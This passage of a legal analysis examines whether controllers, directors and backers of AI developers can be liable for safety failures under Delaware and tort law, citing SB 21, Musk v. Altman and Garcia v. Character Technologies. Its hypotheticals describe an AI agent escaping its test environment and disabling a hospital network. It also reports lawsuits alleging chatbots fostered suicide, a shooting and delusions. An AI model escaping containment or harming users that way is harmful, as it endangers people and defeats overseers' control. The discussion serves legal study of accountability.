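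Delaware's courts hold controlling shareholders, unlike other shareholders, to fiduciary duties. A controller who can tell the board what to do could have it sell him the company's best assets cheaply, and the other shareholders could not stop him. The duties developed around deals of that kind, and it is far from obvious that they cover safety.

### When an owner counts as a controller

A shareholder with a majority of the votes has always counted as a controller. The harder cases concern shareholders with fewer votes. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the French company Alcatel held 43.3 percent of Lynch Communication Systems, and its representatives told the other directors that they had to do as Alcatel said. The directors gave in, and Delaware's Supreme Court agreed that Alcatel was a controller. Judges in later cases looked for "actual control of corporate conduct", as CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026)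 recounts, and weighed evidence such as management roles, contractual rights and a history of deference. They set no minimum shareholding. In 2018 the Delaware Court of Chancery let a suit proceed on the theory that Elon Musk controlled Tesla with 22.1 percent of its shares.

That test might have reached a backer like Microsoft. A plaintiff could have asked the court to infer control from OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models. In March 2025, the Delaware General Assembly ruled out most such arguments with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), usually called SB 21. The act introduced the one-third minimum for owners who can't choose the board on their own. To count as controllers, these owners must also have managerial authority that matches the power of a majority holder. Several holders can form a "control group" if an agreement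 or understanding gives them that power together.

SB 21's one-third test measures a shareholder's voting power in the election of directors, regardless of its share of the profits. Only the OpenAI Foundation's special shares elect OpenAI's directors, so Microsoft would not meet the test even if it owned half of the company's equity.

Plaintiffs will probably argue that the older test survives for disputes that involve no deal with the owner, but the argument looks weak. In its favor, SB 21's definition applies "for purposes of this section", and Faegre Drinker (2026) still lists both tests. But the same section provides that nobody counts as a controller without meeting the new definition, and according to the legislature's synopsis, other shareholders owe no fiduciary duties.

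### Whether a controller must watch over safety

A controller's main duty is loyalty, which chiefly means not using control to take something the other shareholders don't get. Suppose a developer's controller also owns a data-centre company. He makes the developer rent his machines, even though the developer's security staff have warned that they can't isolate AI agents properly. If an agent later escapes, shareholders could challenge the rental contract as self-dealing and claim the cost of the escape as part of the loss.

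SB 21 gives the controller two ways to protect such a contract. He can disclose the material facts to a committee of at least two disinterested directors and win its approval. The committee must have the power to reject the contract, and must act in good faith and without gross negligence. Alternatively, he can make the contract conditional on an informed vote of the disinterested shareholders. If he does neither, he has to show that the terms were fair. The isolation flaw would surely be a material fact, so he would lose the protection if he hid it.

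In most safety failures, there is no contract like this and the owner simply never asked about safety. The closest Delaware authority is a 2024 ruling about Sears Hometown, a retailer controlled by the investor Eddie Lampert. Its board planned to liquidate part of the business. Lampert thought this would destroy value, so he changed the bylaws and removed two directors to prevent it. The Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses his votes to change how the company is run must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence, and found that Lampert's intervention did not breach this duty. The court also recognised that a controller is free not to vote.

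On that reasoning, a founder may be liable for using his control to remove two directors because they insist on delaying a model, but never opening a safety report is not a use of control. Directors owe the oversight duty because the statute gives them the job of managing the company, and officers owe it because the board delegates part of that job to them. A controller who is neither a director nor an officer does not have that job, and so does not owe the duty.

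Delaware imposes directors' liability on owners who formally take over the board's work. In a close corporation, which can have at most thirty shareholders, owners can agree to restrict the board's discretion. Section 350, reproduced in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), makes them liable for "managerial acts or omissions" for as long as their agreement controls the board's decisions. The section can't apply to a listed developer, but it suggests that the legislature knew how to make owners responsible for omissions and chose to do so only in a narrow setting.

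So a controller owes a duty not to exploit its control and a weaker duty not to use it recklessly, but probably no duty to monitor safety. A controller that holds no office in the company is therefore legally safer staying passive. But few individuals who control AI developers are in that position. Mark Zuckerberg owes the oversight duty as Meta's chief executive and chairman, and several of Anthropic's founders are executives there. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust come closer to being pure controllers, because they choose directors but hold no office in the company.

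### What SB 21 took away, and what it left

Since 2025 a controller acting only as a controller owes no damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness. This protection is somewhat better than that of other fiduciaries, because it needs no charter clause and, unlike officers' protection, covers derivative suits. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) nonetheless describes the change as bringing controllers into line with other fiduciaries. If the founder who removed the two cautious directors was grossly negligent, and an escaped agent then cost the company $5 billion, he would owe none of that as a controller.

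A controlling shareholder could still owe damages for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit. Each of these exceptions could support a claim over safety. For example, a founder might order staff to continue tests that the company's published safety framework forbids, while knowing that California law requires the company to follow it. Or he might force an early launch so that he can sell shares before a defect becomes public. As with directors, the plaintiff would have difficulty proving what the shareholder knew.

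The bar also applies only to money damages. Montgomery McCracken's *Delaware’s SB21* describes controllers as owing no duty of care in their own transactions, but the text of the act removes damages and leaves the duty in place. A shareholder who heard about the founder's plan in time could therefore ask a court to block the removal of the two directors. Such an order suits a safety dispute better than damages do, because a court can issue it before anyone gets hurt. But outside shareholders rarely hear about such disputes while they are going on.

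Shareholders challenged the act in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld it on 27 February 2026. The court held that the protections for approved transactions don't unlawfully strip the Court of Chancery of its powers, and that the legislature could cut off claims that had already arisen (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*). Neither holding specifically addressed the bar on damages for carelessness. But Perla, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, read the decision as confirming the legislature's authority to set the standards, so a separate challenge to the bar would be unlikely to succeed.

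SB 21 also covers past conduct, except where someone had sued or demanded records by 17 February 2025. It therefore governs nearly every decision a frontier developer's controller has made.

### A director who serves both an investor and the developer

An investor without control can still influence a developer through a director it names. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court held that someone who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to both companies, even when those duties conflict. A partner at a venture firm who joins a developer's board is in much the same position, with duties to both the firm and the developer.

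Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of a developer that will list its shares in three weeks, and the fund plans to sell $2 billion of stock in the offering. One of the fund's partners, who receives a share of its profits, sits on the developer's seven-member board. The developer's head of security reports that a new model has twice escaped its test environment and that a fix will take two months. Waiting for the fix would delay the launch and probably the listing. The fund expects its shares to sell for 20 percent less after a delay, which would cost it $400 million.

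As a director, she has to ask what is best for the developer. A two-month delay may be worthwhile for a company that expects to operate for decades, but the fund will have sold its stake before most of the benefit arrives. She can tell the board about the fund's plans and leave the vote to the others, or she can stay and vote for the delay. If she knows something about the flaw that the other directors don't, she has to tell them either way.

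Even if she votes for release, a court will normally defer to the board's decision when the other six directors have no such interest and know the facts. If four of the seven are about to sell, a plaintiff can argue that the majority had a conflict and ask the court to make the directors prove that the release was fair to the company. The directors would answer that a high share price benefits every shareholder. Delaware's judges are cautious about treating a wish for quick cash as a conflict, but here these directors would sell before the public learned of the flaw, and the remaining shareholders would bear the loss.

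A director who handles a conflict of interest badly may still owe no damages. In *In re Trados* (2013), directors from venture funds approved the sale of a software company for $60 million. Holders of preferred shares, including the funds, received $52.2 million, managers received the rest, and the ordinary shareholders got nothing. The Court of Chancery found that the directors hadn't followed a fair process, but they won because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale. By the same logic, if directors with a conflict vote to release a flawed model and no accident follows, shareholders would have little to recover.

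Under SB 21, an investor's choice of a director is not, by itself, evidence that the director has a conflict. This helps a retired executive whom a fund picked but doesn't pay. It helps a partner at the fund much less, because her job there is a material relationship. A fund that wants a director whose independence can withstand a lawsuit therefore has some reason to choose an outsider, though an outsider may tell the fund less about what is happening at the company.

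### The charity that controls OpenAI

Nearly all of OpenAI's directors sit on the boards of both the company and the Foundation, so they have loyalties to both. The Foundation's board owes its duties to the charity, its mission and the public, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI before the restructuring. Its directors must further the mission and act with loyalty and care. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the Foundation's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and Delaware's attorney general as their representative.

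The two attorneys general tried to keep directors' two loyalties from conflicting on safety, and OpenAI's corporate charter now contains their rule that directors must disregard shareholders' returns when deciding safety questions. At most companies, a director who votes for an expensive delay might worry about complaints from investors, but an OpenAI director can cite the charter in response.

The same rule could in theory support a suit against directors who knowingly decided a safety question based on launch revenue, since they would be violating the charter. Such a suit would be odd because a shareholder would be complaining that the board cared too much about shareholders. The shareholder would also have to show that the company lost money. The Foundation would have better reasons to sue but, as with an oversight claim, might not want to.

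The safety and security committee belongs to the charity, and the company must give it, by contract, "an effective approval right" over actions that concern safety. The committee can halt a release even when the release falls within the company's own risk thresholds. If the developer in the earlier example were OpenAI, this committee could impose the two-month delay, and the fund's partner would have no vote on it.

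The committee can halt a release, but it doesn't have to do so whenever someone raises a concern. If its members carelessly allowed a dangerous model to be released, they would be liable to the charity for breaching their duty of care, and an attorney general would probably have to bring the case. OpenAI's other shareholders might try to sue the Foundation as the company's controller, but SB 21 would bar damages for carelessness.

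California kept several ways to check on the arrangement. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors, and it pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review the plan. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But OpenAI and the attorney general are the only parties to the agreement, and it gives the public no express right to enforce it. The control provisions also last only while the Foundation keeps its special shares, which its board can decide to give up.

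Some critics doubted that the charity would ever use its powers. One of them, Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, testified at a trial in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models, and that its requests for more data had held up others. His testimony partly answers the critics. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, calls it encouraging but notes that Kolter gave few details about when or why the delays happened.

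The group also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Kolter was still the only director who served just the charity in September 2026, a month before the deadline for naming a second.

### Knowingly helping a breach

An investor that doesn't control the company or appoint any directors can still owe damages if it helps someone else breach a fiduciary duty. In Delaware, a plaintiff must prove that a fiduciary relationship existed, that the fiduciary breached it, that the defendant knowingly participated, and that the breach caused a loss. SB 21 expressly preserves these claims against anyone who knowingly aids a breach by directors. People injured by an AI system would bring a related claim, for aiding a tort.

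Delaware's Supreme Court has recently made aiding a breach harder to prove. In *Mindbody* (2024), the buyer, the private-equity firm Vista, had a chance to review a misleading account of the sale before Mindbody sent it to shareholders, but didn't correct it. The court held that passive awareness of someone else's breach was not enough for liability. In *Columbia Pipeline* (2025), the court threw out an award of about $400 million against another buyer, requiring proof that the buyer actually knew of the breach and knew that its own conduct was wrongful.

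These rulings would help a cloud company that learns a developer's directors are ignoring containment failures and keeps supplying computing power under its contract. The company would face a much greater risk of liability if it threatened to cut off that supply unless the directors dropped a planned delay. Here too, a backer has less legal risk if it stays out of the developer's decisions, although in this case staying out may be what safety requires.

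An investor that aids a breach can also owe damages when the directors don't, because exculpation protects directors from paying for carelessness but doesn't protect those who helped them. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an award of $75.8 million against a bank that had misled a company's board during a sale. The company's charter shielded the directors from damages because their breach was one of care. An investor that hid alarming test results from a developer's board could be in the bank's position if the directors then released the model without asking enough questions.

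### Musk v. Altman

The best-known attempt to hold an AI developer's backer liable in this way concerned OpenAI's charitable mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI created a commercial arm and moved nearly all of its staff and intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

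Musk sued in August 2024. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI held the money for a specific public purpose, and that OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman had betrayed that purpose. He accused Microsoft of aiding them. He wanted the restructuring undone and money paid to the charity. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* put the sum at up to $134 billion, while Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) put it at $150 billion.

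On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in northern California sent most of the case to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She dismissed two claims against Microsoft, for interfering with a contract and for unjust enrichment, but kept the claim for aiding a breach. She applied California law, under which the defendant must know that the other person's conduct is a breach and give substantial assistance or encouragement. Microsoft disputed only the knowledge requirement.

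California requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong, and a hunch that something is "fishy" won't do. But a plaintiff can prove knowledge from circumstances suggesting that the defendant must have known. Gonzalez Rogers found "considerable evidence" of that kind:

- In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build a closed, for-profit business on top.
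- Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020 recorded a worry about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", presumably, OpenAI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's view of a "closed openai".
- Microsoft executives knew about the charitable mission and about Musk's role as a major donor. They had also seen a 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

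Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had promised in their contracts that the deals broke no obligation to anyone. Gonzalez Rogers thought this contradicted Musk's account but didn't refute it. A backer therefore can't rely on a standard contractual promise if its own executives have written down their doubts. Scott's email raised a fair question, and eight years later it helped send Microsoft to trial. Other executives may decide to investigate such doubts properly or to stop putting them in emails.

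The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. By then, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing, the aiding claim was the only one Microsoft faced at trial. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates for the three counts were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he had discovered the full extent of the wrong only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. The defence pointed out that the commercial arm and Microsoft's first investment had both been public since 2019.

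Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that the jurors never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach, because they found that the main claims had been filed too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, and said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. She had largely kept evidence about AI safety out of the trial. She told the lawyers that a court might one day try a case about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

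Musk promised to appeal but could not do so immediately because other claims in the lawsuit were still open. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the part he had lost, and the next day the judge formally adopted the jury's verdict. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account from after 10 August 2026, reported that the judge had not yet granted his request and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims, mostly about competition between OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, were continuing alongside court-ordered mediation. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is in a different case, about trade secrets.

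Even after the verdict, no court has decided whether Musk's gifts to OpenAI created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached one, or whether Microsoft knowingly helped. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January that a donor like Musk may sue to enforce a charitable trust, but other courts don't have to follow her, and no appeals court has reviewed the point in this case. She found only that a jury could reasonably have decided either way on Microsoft's knowledge.

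Musk argued that OpenAI had misused a charitable gift, so the case also did not address whether a backer aids a breach by continuing to fund a developer after learning that its models are dangerous. A shareholder suing a backer over safety would first have to prove that the developer's directors had acted disloyally or carelessly, and then that the backer knew this and helped them.

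## How injured people can sue owners and backers

Injured people sue over their own injuries, so unlike a shareholder who sues a backer over safety, they don't have to prove that the directors wronged the company. Their main obstacle is limited liability, but it doesn't protect owners from liability for their own wrongs. For example, a shareholder in a trucking company who runs someone over in one of its trucks can still be sued.

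Veil piercing removes limited liability. Under the other theories, the plaintiff claims the owner itself did something wrong, so the owner's conduct matters much more than the size of its stake.

Suppose the developer whose AI agent disabled the hospital's network has gone bankrupt, and the families of the dead patients are looking for someone else to sue. The founder controls the developer. A cloud company owns a fifth of the shares, supplies the computing power and lent engineers who reviewed the containment tests. It also named one director and sends an observer to board meetings. A pension fund owns 1 percent and has never spoken to anyone at the developer.

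### Making an owner pay the company's debts

To pierce the veil under Delaware law, the families would have to show that the founder and the developer operated as a single economic unit, and that he misused the company's separate status in a way that amounts to fraud or a similar injustice. Judges look at whether the company had enough money for its line of business, whether it kept its own accounts and held real board meetings, and whether the owner drained its cash. An unpaid judgment alone isn't enough of an injustice, since plaintiffs generally try to pierce the veil only when the company can't pay. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation, although some California judges have applied California law.

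California's test is somewhat easier for injured people to meet. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a girl had drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets. Her parents won a $10,000 judgment but couldn't collect it. California's Supreme Court said owners can be personally liable if they give a company too little capital and take an active part in running it. The court still overturned the parents' judgment against one of the people behind the pool, because he had never had a chance to contest the company's negligence.

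Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) counted about 1,600 American cases in which judges decided whether to pierce the veil, meaning to hold shareholders liable for their company's debts. They did so in about 40 percent of all the cases and about 31 percent of those over injuries and other torts. None of the successful claims was against the shareholders of a public company. The count leaves out claims that settled or that nobody thought worth bringing, so the percentages are a poor guide to the odds in a new case.

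Megan Garcia has tried the alter ego theory against the founders of Character Technologies, which made the chatbot app Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. She sued the company, Google, and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The founders objected that a Florida court had no authority over them personally, and Garcia replied that the company was merely their alter ego. Under Florida's test, she needed facts suggesting that they dominated the company completely, that they used it for fraud or some other improper purpose, and that this use injured her.

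Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the objection in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Garcia alleged that the founders personally wrote much of the underlying model, set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, and later returned to Google, leaving the company a shell. Conway thought these allegations could conceivably support the theory and gave Garcia time to collect evidence. She did not decide whether the founders owed damages.

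In the hospital case, the founder is the only realistic target. The cloud company's stake is far too small for it to dominate the developer, and its director and observer are not owners. The founder would have a good defense if the developer had once held billions of dollars and lost them in the accident. His defense would be weaker if he had put the riskiest tests into a subsidiary with little money and no insurance.

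An owner's intervention on safety would add little to the families' case. Asking for another test is ordinary behavior for an owner, and domination has to be a pattern across the whole business. Active involvement does count against an owner under *Minton*, but a founder who runs the company every day is involved whether or not he asks about safety.

### Running the dangerous activity

The leading case on direct participation concerned a polluted chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had owned the company that ran the plant from 1965 to 1972. A federal statute makes anyone who operated a polluted site help pay for its cleanup, and the government argued that CPC was an operator. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held unanimously that controlling a subsidiary does not make the parent an operator of the subsidiary's plant.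 The parent is an operator only if it manages operations connected with the pollution itself, such as disposing of waste or deciding how to comply with environmental rules.

The Court said that an owner can monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable. The same people can sit on both boards, and judges will presume that they act for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. But CPC had employed an environmental official, G.R.D. Williams, who held no position at the subsidiary and played a prominent part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine what he had done.

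Under this presumption, if the cloud company's director votes to approve a containment method, a court would normally treat her vote as the developer's decision. The observer and the visiting engineers hold no office at the developer, so any order they give looks more like the cloud company's own act. OpenAI's Foundation is in a similar position because the chair of its safety committee sat only on the Foundation's board in September 2026. It would be hard to describe the committee's approval of a release as anyone's decision but the Foundation's.

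*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, so judges in an ordinary injury case don't have to follow it, but several states have similar rules. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire alleged that the parent company had imposed budget cuts that left the refinery unable to train its staff properly. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable just for setting a tight budget, but can be liable if it also directs how the subsidiary carries out the cuts, overrides the subsidiary's own judgment and interests, and could have foreseen the injuries. The court let the case continue.

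Under that rule, the founder could be held liable if he had ordered the developer to cut containment testing from two months to one week. So could the cloud company, if it had made the same demand and had the power to enforce it. The company would probably not be liable for merely refusing to invest more money, even if the developer then had to cut its safety staff.

Directors can also be liable to injured people for their own part in a tort. California's Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A condominium resident had put up extra lights after a burglary, and the association's board ordered her to stop using them. An intruder attacked her on the first night without them. The court held that directors can be personally liable for harm they authorized or directed. They can also be liable if they knew or should have known about a hazard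 under their control and carelessly failed to act, provided a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

That is much less than the bad faith a shareholder has to prove. An exculpation clause wouldn't help the director, because it covers only claims by the company and its shareholders. A bankrupt company may be unable to indemnify her, and directors' insurance commonly excludes claims for bodily injury. An outside director would still have a good defense if she had reasonably relied on the security staff. The families' claim would be strongest against a chief executive who had overruled those staff.

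An owner's safety intervention makes it easier to prove that the owner took part in the developer's safety decisions. The families must also show that the owner acted carelessly and that its carelessness contributed to the deaths. If the visiting engineer demanded another three weeks of testing, he took part in those decisions, but the extra tests probably didn't cause the attack. If he wrongly told the developer that its isolation method was sound, the families have a much better claim.

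### Doing safety work badly

Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many courts follow, deals with people who take on a protective task for someone else. Someone who does this, and should recognize that the task is necessary to protect others, can be liable for physical harm if he does it carelessly. The plaintiff also has to prove at least one of three further facts:

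- The carelessness increased the risk.
- The defendant took over a duty that the company owed to the people who were hurt.
- The harm happened because the company or the injured people relied on the work.

A careless extra safety check often doesn't make anyone less safe. If the developer ran all its tests and the cloud company's engineers then skimmed the results, the engineers' mistake may have changed nothing. But if the developer let its own reviewers go because the cloud company had agreed to do their job, the families could argue that the developer relied on the engineers, and perhaps that the cloud company had taken over the developer's duty.

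A shareholder's liability can be hard to predict, as two 1998 decisions about Dow Chemical show. The company owned half of Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, and had studied the safety of silicones for it. Women who said that implants had made them ill sued Dow Chemical over that research. In *Artiglio v. Corning*, California's Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it should have seen its general research as necessary for their protection. In *Dow Chemical v. Mahlum*, Nevada's Supreme Court upheld an award of about $4 million against the company for negligently performing the testing it had taken on, but threw out $10 million in punitive damages.

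The California decision would help a backer that paid for general research on AI safety. It would be less help to one that tested a particular model shortly before release, knowing that the developer was waiting for the results. Section 324A could apply to any of the four positions, but the cloud company is the most natural target because its engineers did the work. The observer who only read their report took on none of that work. The founder's liability under the section would depend on whether he had personally promised to handle containment or had left it to the developer's staff.

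Of all the theories, this one depends most directly on a safety intervention, because a backer that does no safety work can't be liable for doing it badly. A backer that does intervene is responsible only for the task it took on. For example, engineers who agreed to check whether an agent could escape a test did not also agree to check whether a chatbot would encourage suicide.

### The English rule on published safety policies

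English law gives more weight to what a parent company says in public. About 1,800 Zambian villagers sued Vedanta Resources, a British company, over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court decided that their claim against the parent was arguable and could go ahead in England. According to Lord Briggs, a parent's duty depends on how far it takes over, supervises or advises on the activity that caused the harm. Owning the subsidiary allows the parent to do those things but doesn't require it to.

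Briggs rejected the argument that a parent can never owe a duty merely by laying down policies for the whole group. A duty may arise if those policies are badly flawed, or if the parent trains the subsidiary's staff and enforces the rules. A parent may even owe a duty if it only claims in published material to supervise its subsidiaries, because by doing nothing it may abandon a responsibility it publicly accepted. Vedanta had published a report describing its board's oversight of environmental standards at its subsidiaries, and the report mentioned problems at this mine. The company settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no court decided whether it had owed the villagers a duty.

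American judges following *Bestfoods* would treat general safety policies as a normal part of ownership, but a plaintiff in Florida has pleaded facts that would suit the English rule. In *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman wounded in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and that the Foundation sets OpenAI's safety mission and publishes the safety standards for its models. She also sued Sam Altman and several OpenAI companies, but not Microsoft or any other investor. Victims' families and other survivors have brought similar suits. OpenAI argues that established law doesn't allow such claims and has asked the court to dismiss the amended versions, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

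The Foundation received the safety committee's contractual power over releases six months after the shooting, so Mall would need evidence of what the nonprofit did before then. Plaintiffs suing over a later injury could point to an agreement that gives the committee power over the exact decision they complain about, but they would still have to show that the committee used that power carelessly or wrongly failed to use it.

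The English rule could apply to an American owner if people were injured in England, because English courts normally apply the law of the place where the damage happened. The rule matters most for Alphabet, whose Google DeepMind unit is based in London. Of the four positions, the rule is aimed at the controller. An English judge would be likely to find that a minority backer owed injured people a duty only if the backer went well beyond publishing principles, for example by supervising the tests itself.

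### Supplying part of the product

Garcia's case against Google didn't depend on how much Google had invested. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on a chatbot called LaMDA. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused on safety grounds. Some of its employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. The two men left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

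In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the start-up with cloud services and specialized chips in return for a convertible note, a form of debt that can turn into shares. In August 2024, about six months after Sewell's death, the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model, rehired both founders and hired other important staff. Google also gave up the note. Conway took these facts from Garcia's complaint and had to assume they were true. Garcia initially sued Alphabet too, but told the judge in April 2025 that she wanted to drop it from the case.

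Garcia argued first that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. Under the rule that Conway applied, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The supplier can also be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Google answered that the app contained none of its proprietary parts.

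Conway agreed that Google would have supplied nothing if the start-up had merely used techniques that Google had published, like LaMDA's. But Garcia alleged that engineers first built the app's model at Google, that Google contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips. Conway found these allegations together were enough to let the claim continue.

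The chips seem to be the weaker part of that reasoning. They let the app run, but they had nothing to do with the defect Garcia complained of, which was the app's humanlike manner. The alleged transfer of the model is much more closely connected to that defect. If courts treated computing power as a component of any app that depended on it, they could hold an electricity company liable on the same grounds.

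In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that any company that offers its model for others to build on might become strictly liable for their products, meaning liable even if it had been careful. He thinks model makers would respond by keeping their models to themselves. He may be overstating the ruling, since Judge Conway relied on an unusually close history between the two companies. She also treated the app as a product only for defects in its design, and excluded claims about the ideas or expression in it. Another judge might decide that a chatbot is a service, and the component claim would then fail.

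In the hospital case, the cloud company's liability as a component supplier depends on what it supplied. Money isn't a component, and standard computing power probably isn't a defective one. Software meant to keep the agent inside its test environment could be a defective component. If the company's engineers redesigned the developer's safeguards, that would also help the families show that it played a substantial part in the product's design. The founder, the directors and the observer don't supply components as individuals.

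### Knowingly helping someone else's tort

Garcia also argued that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's tort. As in Musk's claim against Microsoft, she needed to show actual knowledge and substantial help. Routine services don't count as substantial help.

The Supreme Court set a demanding standard for aiding-and-abetting claims in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group used their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that the group had accounts, but they had treated it like their other users and had done nothing to assist the attack. Under the Court's test, a defendant must have consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. Strong evidence of knowledge can partly make up for weaker evidence of help,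 and vice versa. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal antiterrorism statute, but the Court drew its reasoning from the general law of aiding and abetting, and judges now use that reasoning in other kinds of cases.

Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its models supported an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. She compared this with a case in which a bank's investigator had found unusual activity in a fraudster's accounts. She distinguished *Taamneh* on substantial help because Twitter's services were open to everyone, whereas Google's were available only to sophisticated customers. According to Garcia, Google had also tailored its services to the start-up's needs.

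NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology industry groups, objected to that distinction when they supported Google's request for an early appeal. They argued that in the supposed customization, the start-up only chose and configured tools from Google's public catalog, as any business customer does. If this counts as substantial help, they wrote, nearly every provider of cloud computing, payments or messaging faces a similar risk, although none can review what every customer does. They read *Taamneh* as requiring intentional participation in the wrongful act.

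The groups seem right about ordinary cloud services. A provider that rents standard servers to thousands of businesses is much more like Twitter than an accomplice. Two weeks after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court took a similar view in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). It held that gun makers hadn't aided illegal sales merely by continuing to supply dealers when they knew some unidentified dealers broke the law.

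The groups' argument is weaker when applied to Google's own history. Their brief focused on cloud services and didn't address the allegation that Google had built the underlying model and rejected it as unsafe. The argument would also fit some frontier developers badly. Amazon has built data centers around Anthropic's needs, and Anthropic has helped Amazon design chips. Amazon couldn't easily claim that it treats Anthropic like every other customer, although the relationship wouldn't prove that Amazon knew of any tort.

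Goldman questions Conway's inference about knowledge. Google employees had raised concerns about LaMDA in 2021, but the founders may have changed the model afterwards, or Google may have believed they had dealt with the problem. Conway couldn't consider evidence of either possibility at that early stage. She could have reached a different result once both sides had produced their documents.

No appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle all of Garcia's claims, including those against Google and the founders. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't publish the terms, so nobody outside the settlement knows how much Google paid, if anything. Conway's order shows that one judge was willing to let such claims continue, but she did not find that Google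 had supplied a defective component or aided a tort.

Aiding and abetting could apply to all four positions in the hospital case. The observer is unlikely to help the developer much himself, but what he learns at board meetings may prove what the cloud company knew. If he heard about two earlier escapes and the cloud company then sent extra staff to get the next test running on time, the families could point to both knowledge and help. Their claim would be weaker if the company had only kept supplying servers under its existing contract.

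A safety intervention can be evidence for either side. If the cloud company wrote to the developer demanding that it fix the isolation flaw, the families could use the letter to prove that the cloud company knew about the danger, while the cloud company could use it to argue that it had tried to prevent the harm and took no part in the wrongdoing. That defense would be weaker if the developer refused and the cloud company kept helping with the tests.

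### The claims against Microsoft and OpenAI's unnamed investors

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. On 11 December, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft, and unnamed OpenAI employees and investors in San Francisco (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025).

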